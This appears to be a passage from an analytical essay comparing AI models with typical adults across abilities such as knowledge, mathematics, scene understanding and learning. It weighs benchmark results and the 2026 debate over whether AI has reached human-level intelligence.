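### The comparison by ability

| Ability | Best current evidence | People compared | AI against a typical adult |
|---|---|---|---|
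| Academic knowledge | 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, against 65–70% for people | Specialists in their own field | Above |
| Language | Verbal score of 141 for GPT-4o on an IQ test in 2024 (average 100) | Adults aged 25 to 29 | Above |
| Mathematics | Proofs of long-standing open problems | Mathematicians | Above |
| New abstract puzzles | 97.7% for Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup | Members of the public who completed each level | Above |
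| Everyday common sense | 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra on *Humanity's First Exam*, against 90.8%; 86.6% for Fable 5.1 on SimpleBench, against 83.7% | Four raters per question; nine people | Near |
| Learning a game from practice | Almost as much improvement as people over ten games | People playing the same game | Near |
| Seeing what a scene implies | 55.4% for Gemini 4 Argon, against 93.1% | 20 professional annotators | Below |
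| Learning and remembering over weeks | No comparison | None | Unknown |
| Judging one's own work | Mollick's examples | None | Unknown |
| Hearing and speech | 58.4% for Gemini 4 Argon on Scale Labs' AudioMultiChallenge, a test of spoken conversation | None | Unknown |

The models are ahead on both tests of common sense, but the human groups are too small and the conditions too different to justify a rating above "near". The language score comes from an old model, and newer models do even better on vocabulary, so the verdict on language is safer.

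The one clear weakness in the table is in looking at an ordinary scene and understanding what is going on.

### The dispute over whether human-level AI has arrived

Chen and colleagues argued in Nature in February 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. They count a system as generally intelligent if it performs well in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Johnson, writing for the University of California, quotes Chen's conclusion that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

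Much of their case is that some requirements are unfair. They argue that a machine shouldn't have to be perfect or able to do everything, since no person is. It also needn't think as people do or surpass them. They then sort the positive evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert problem solving and revolutionary discovery. In their view, the leading models had reached the first two, and hardly any people reach the third.

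Chen and colleagues are right that nobody should demand more of a machine than of a person. But they are asking whether AI has crossed a threshold, not whether it ranks above a typical adult. A system can be generally intelligent and still be worse than most people at something important. When critics point to abilities that AI lacks, Chen and colleagues reply that humans can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. That reply doesn't help with *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, because ordinary people routinely judge whether a car will fit into a space.

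Their evidence was also weaker when they wrote than it is now. A month later, the best model scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. By December, models had mastered those games and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which might well count as the third level.

Several people objected to their argument:

- Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, summarises his letter to Nature, which argues that only one of the two minds is a black box. We don't fully understand human thought, but we built language models and know how they work, so he thinks it is a mistake to treat both as unknown systems and compare only what they produce.
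- *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), another letter to Nature, argues that tests of behaviour may reward pattern matching instead of real understanding.
- *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects to the question itself and to the way Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same.

Vannacci is right that we know how developers train these models. But we can't tell whether a network can prove a theorem or read a face just from knowing that it learned to predict words, so researchers still have to test it. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, similarly says that we lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci's asymmetry does matter for abilities that nobody has tested, since a machine that works differently from us may lack skills that a person with the same scores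 would have.

The worry about pattern matching was more persuasive at the start of the year, before AI had found proofs that no mathematician had.

#### OpenAI's "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that Brockman did not claim that Astra had passed a test for AGI. Brockman said it was not unreasonable to believe that the era had begun and that people might later see this moment as its start. He also described AGI as more of a mission or a spiritual concept. It is hard to see what result could disprove such a statement. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI" because the public evidence doesn't show that it can cope with the full range of real life.

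The researchers Musser interviewed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagree mostly because they set different standards. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could already attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however badly. He treats generality and level of ability as separate questions. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than people read, which today's models don't do.

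Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, says that Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. He is comparing Astra with himself, a leading AI researcher. If a model can do most of what Goertzel does at his desk, it is far ahead of a typical adult at those tasks.

Mollick also uses experts as his standard, asking whether an AI is as good as most of them at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. He says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asks for the full range of human cognitive abilities at a reasonably consistent level. The results on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* show that current models don't yet meet that standard. Bauschard also reports Hassabis's suggestion of training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, a test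 that practically nobody alive in 1910 would have passed.

### The answer under each reading of "smarter"

| Reading | Answer in December 2026 | One result that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Neither side is ahead on everything | A model matching people on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* would change it to "unknown" |
| Higher weighted total | AI is probably ahead, but not under every reasonable set of weights | A poor result for memory over weeks could put people ahead |
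| Success at more goals in more environments | AI is probably ahead at a computer; unknown for everyday life | A test of tasks sampled from ordinary people's days |
| Faster learning | About level over ten games; unknown over weeks | A model clearly ahead of people on EBR-bench, or a first test over weeks |
| Greater practical effect | AI is ahead on computer work with expert guidance; unknown without it | A model running a small business unaided for a year |

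AI does not **dominate** while people are far ahead at understanding scenes. Even if a new model closed that gap, no one could claim that AI dominates because of the three unknown abilities.

**The weighted total** needs numbers, and the real distances on most of these abilities are unknown. As a rough check, count every "above" as +2 standard deviations, every "near" as 0 and every "below" as −2. With equal weights, the result depends on the three unknown abilities:

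| If the unknown abilities are all | AI's average over ten abilities |
|---|---|
| Strengths (+2) | +1.2 |
| Level with a typical adult (0) | +0.6 |
| Serious weaknesses (−2) | 0 |

With equal weights, therefore, the AI is never behind. Suppose instead that each ability can have from 5% to 20% of the weight. If the unknown abilities are level with a typical adult's, the weights least favourable to the AI assign 20% to understanding scenes and 5% to each of its four strengths, which produces a tie. If the unknown abilities are serious weaknesses, the AI could be one standard deviation behind.

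Someone who thinks the models remember poorly over weeks and can't judge their own work can therefore defend ranking them below a typical adult, but only by giving little weight to knowledge, language, mathematics and abstract reasoning. If a new model matched people at understanding scenes and the unknown abilities turned out to be ordinary, it would be ahead of a typical adult by at least 0.4 under all of these weights.

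**Success across environments** is hard to judge because nobody has tested people and AI on a representative sample of everyday tasks. For paid work at a computer, Gemini 4 Carbon's 45.9% on Agents' Last Exam is probably far above what a typical adult would score. But agents are a long way from replacing the people trained for such work. The best model on Scale Labs' Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance-style remote work, is Claude Opus 5.5, which scores only 21%.

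The comparison on **faster learning** depends on whether learning before the test counts. If only learning during the test counts, the best models are close to people on EBR-bench and use fewer actions than people in the ARC-AGI-3 games. If earlier learning also counts, people are far ahead, because the models have trained on a large part of the internet and people need far less than that to learn a board game. Bach's objection assumes that earlier learning counts.

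A comparison of **practical effect** should give one copy of a model and one person the same time and budget. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) says that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can reliably do weeks of human work when somebody guides them well. For example, Mollick had Fable 5.1 reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library in 3D from videos, photographs and two catalogues. The model placed about 5,000 identified books among 27,000 shelf slots and marked each as certain, a guess or unknown. A typical adult with a computer probably wouldn't finish such a project in a few weeks.

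The guidance came from an expert, however, and results are less impressive without a person to catch mistakes. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong later found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the employee standard either. A typical adult would probably fall short of it too, but no one has given the same tasks to a group of ordinary adults.
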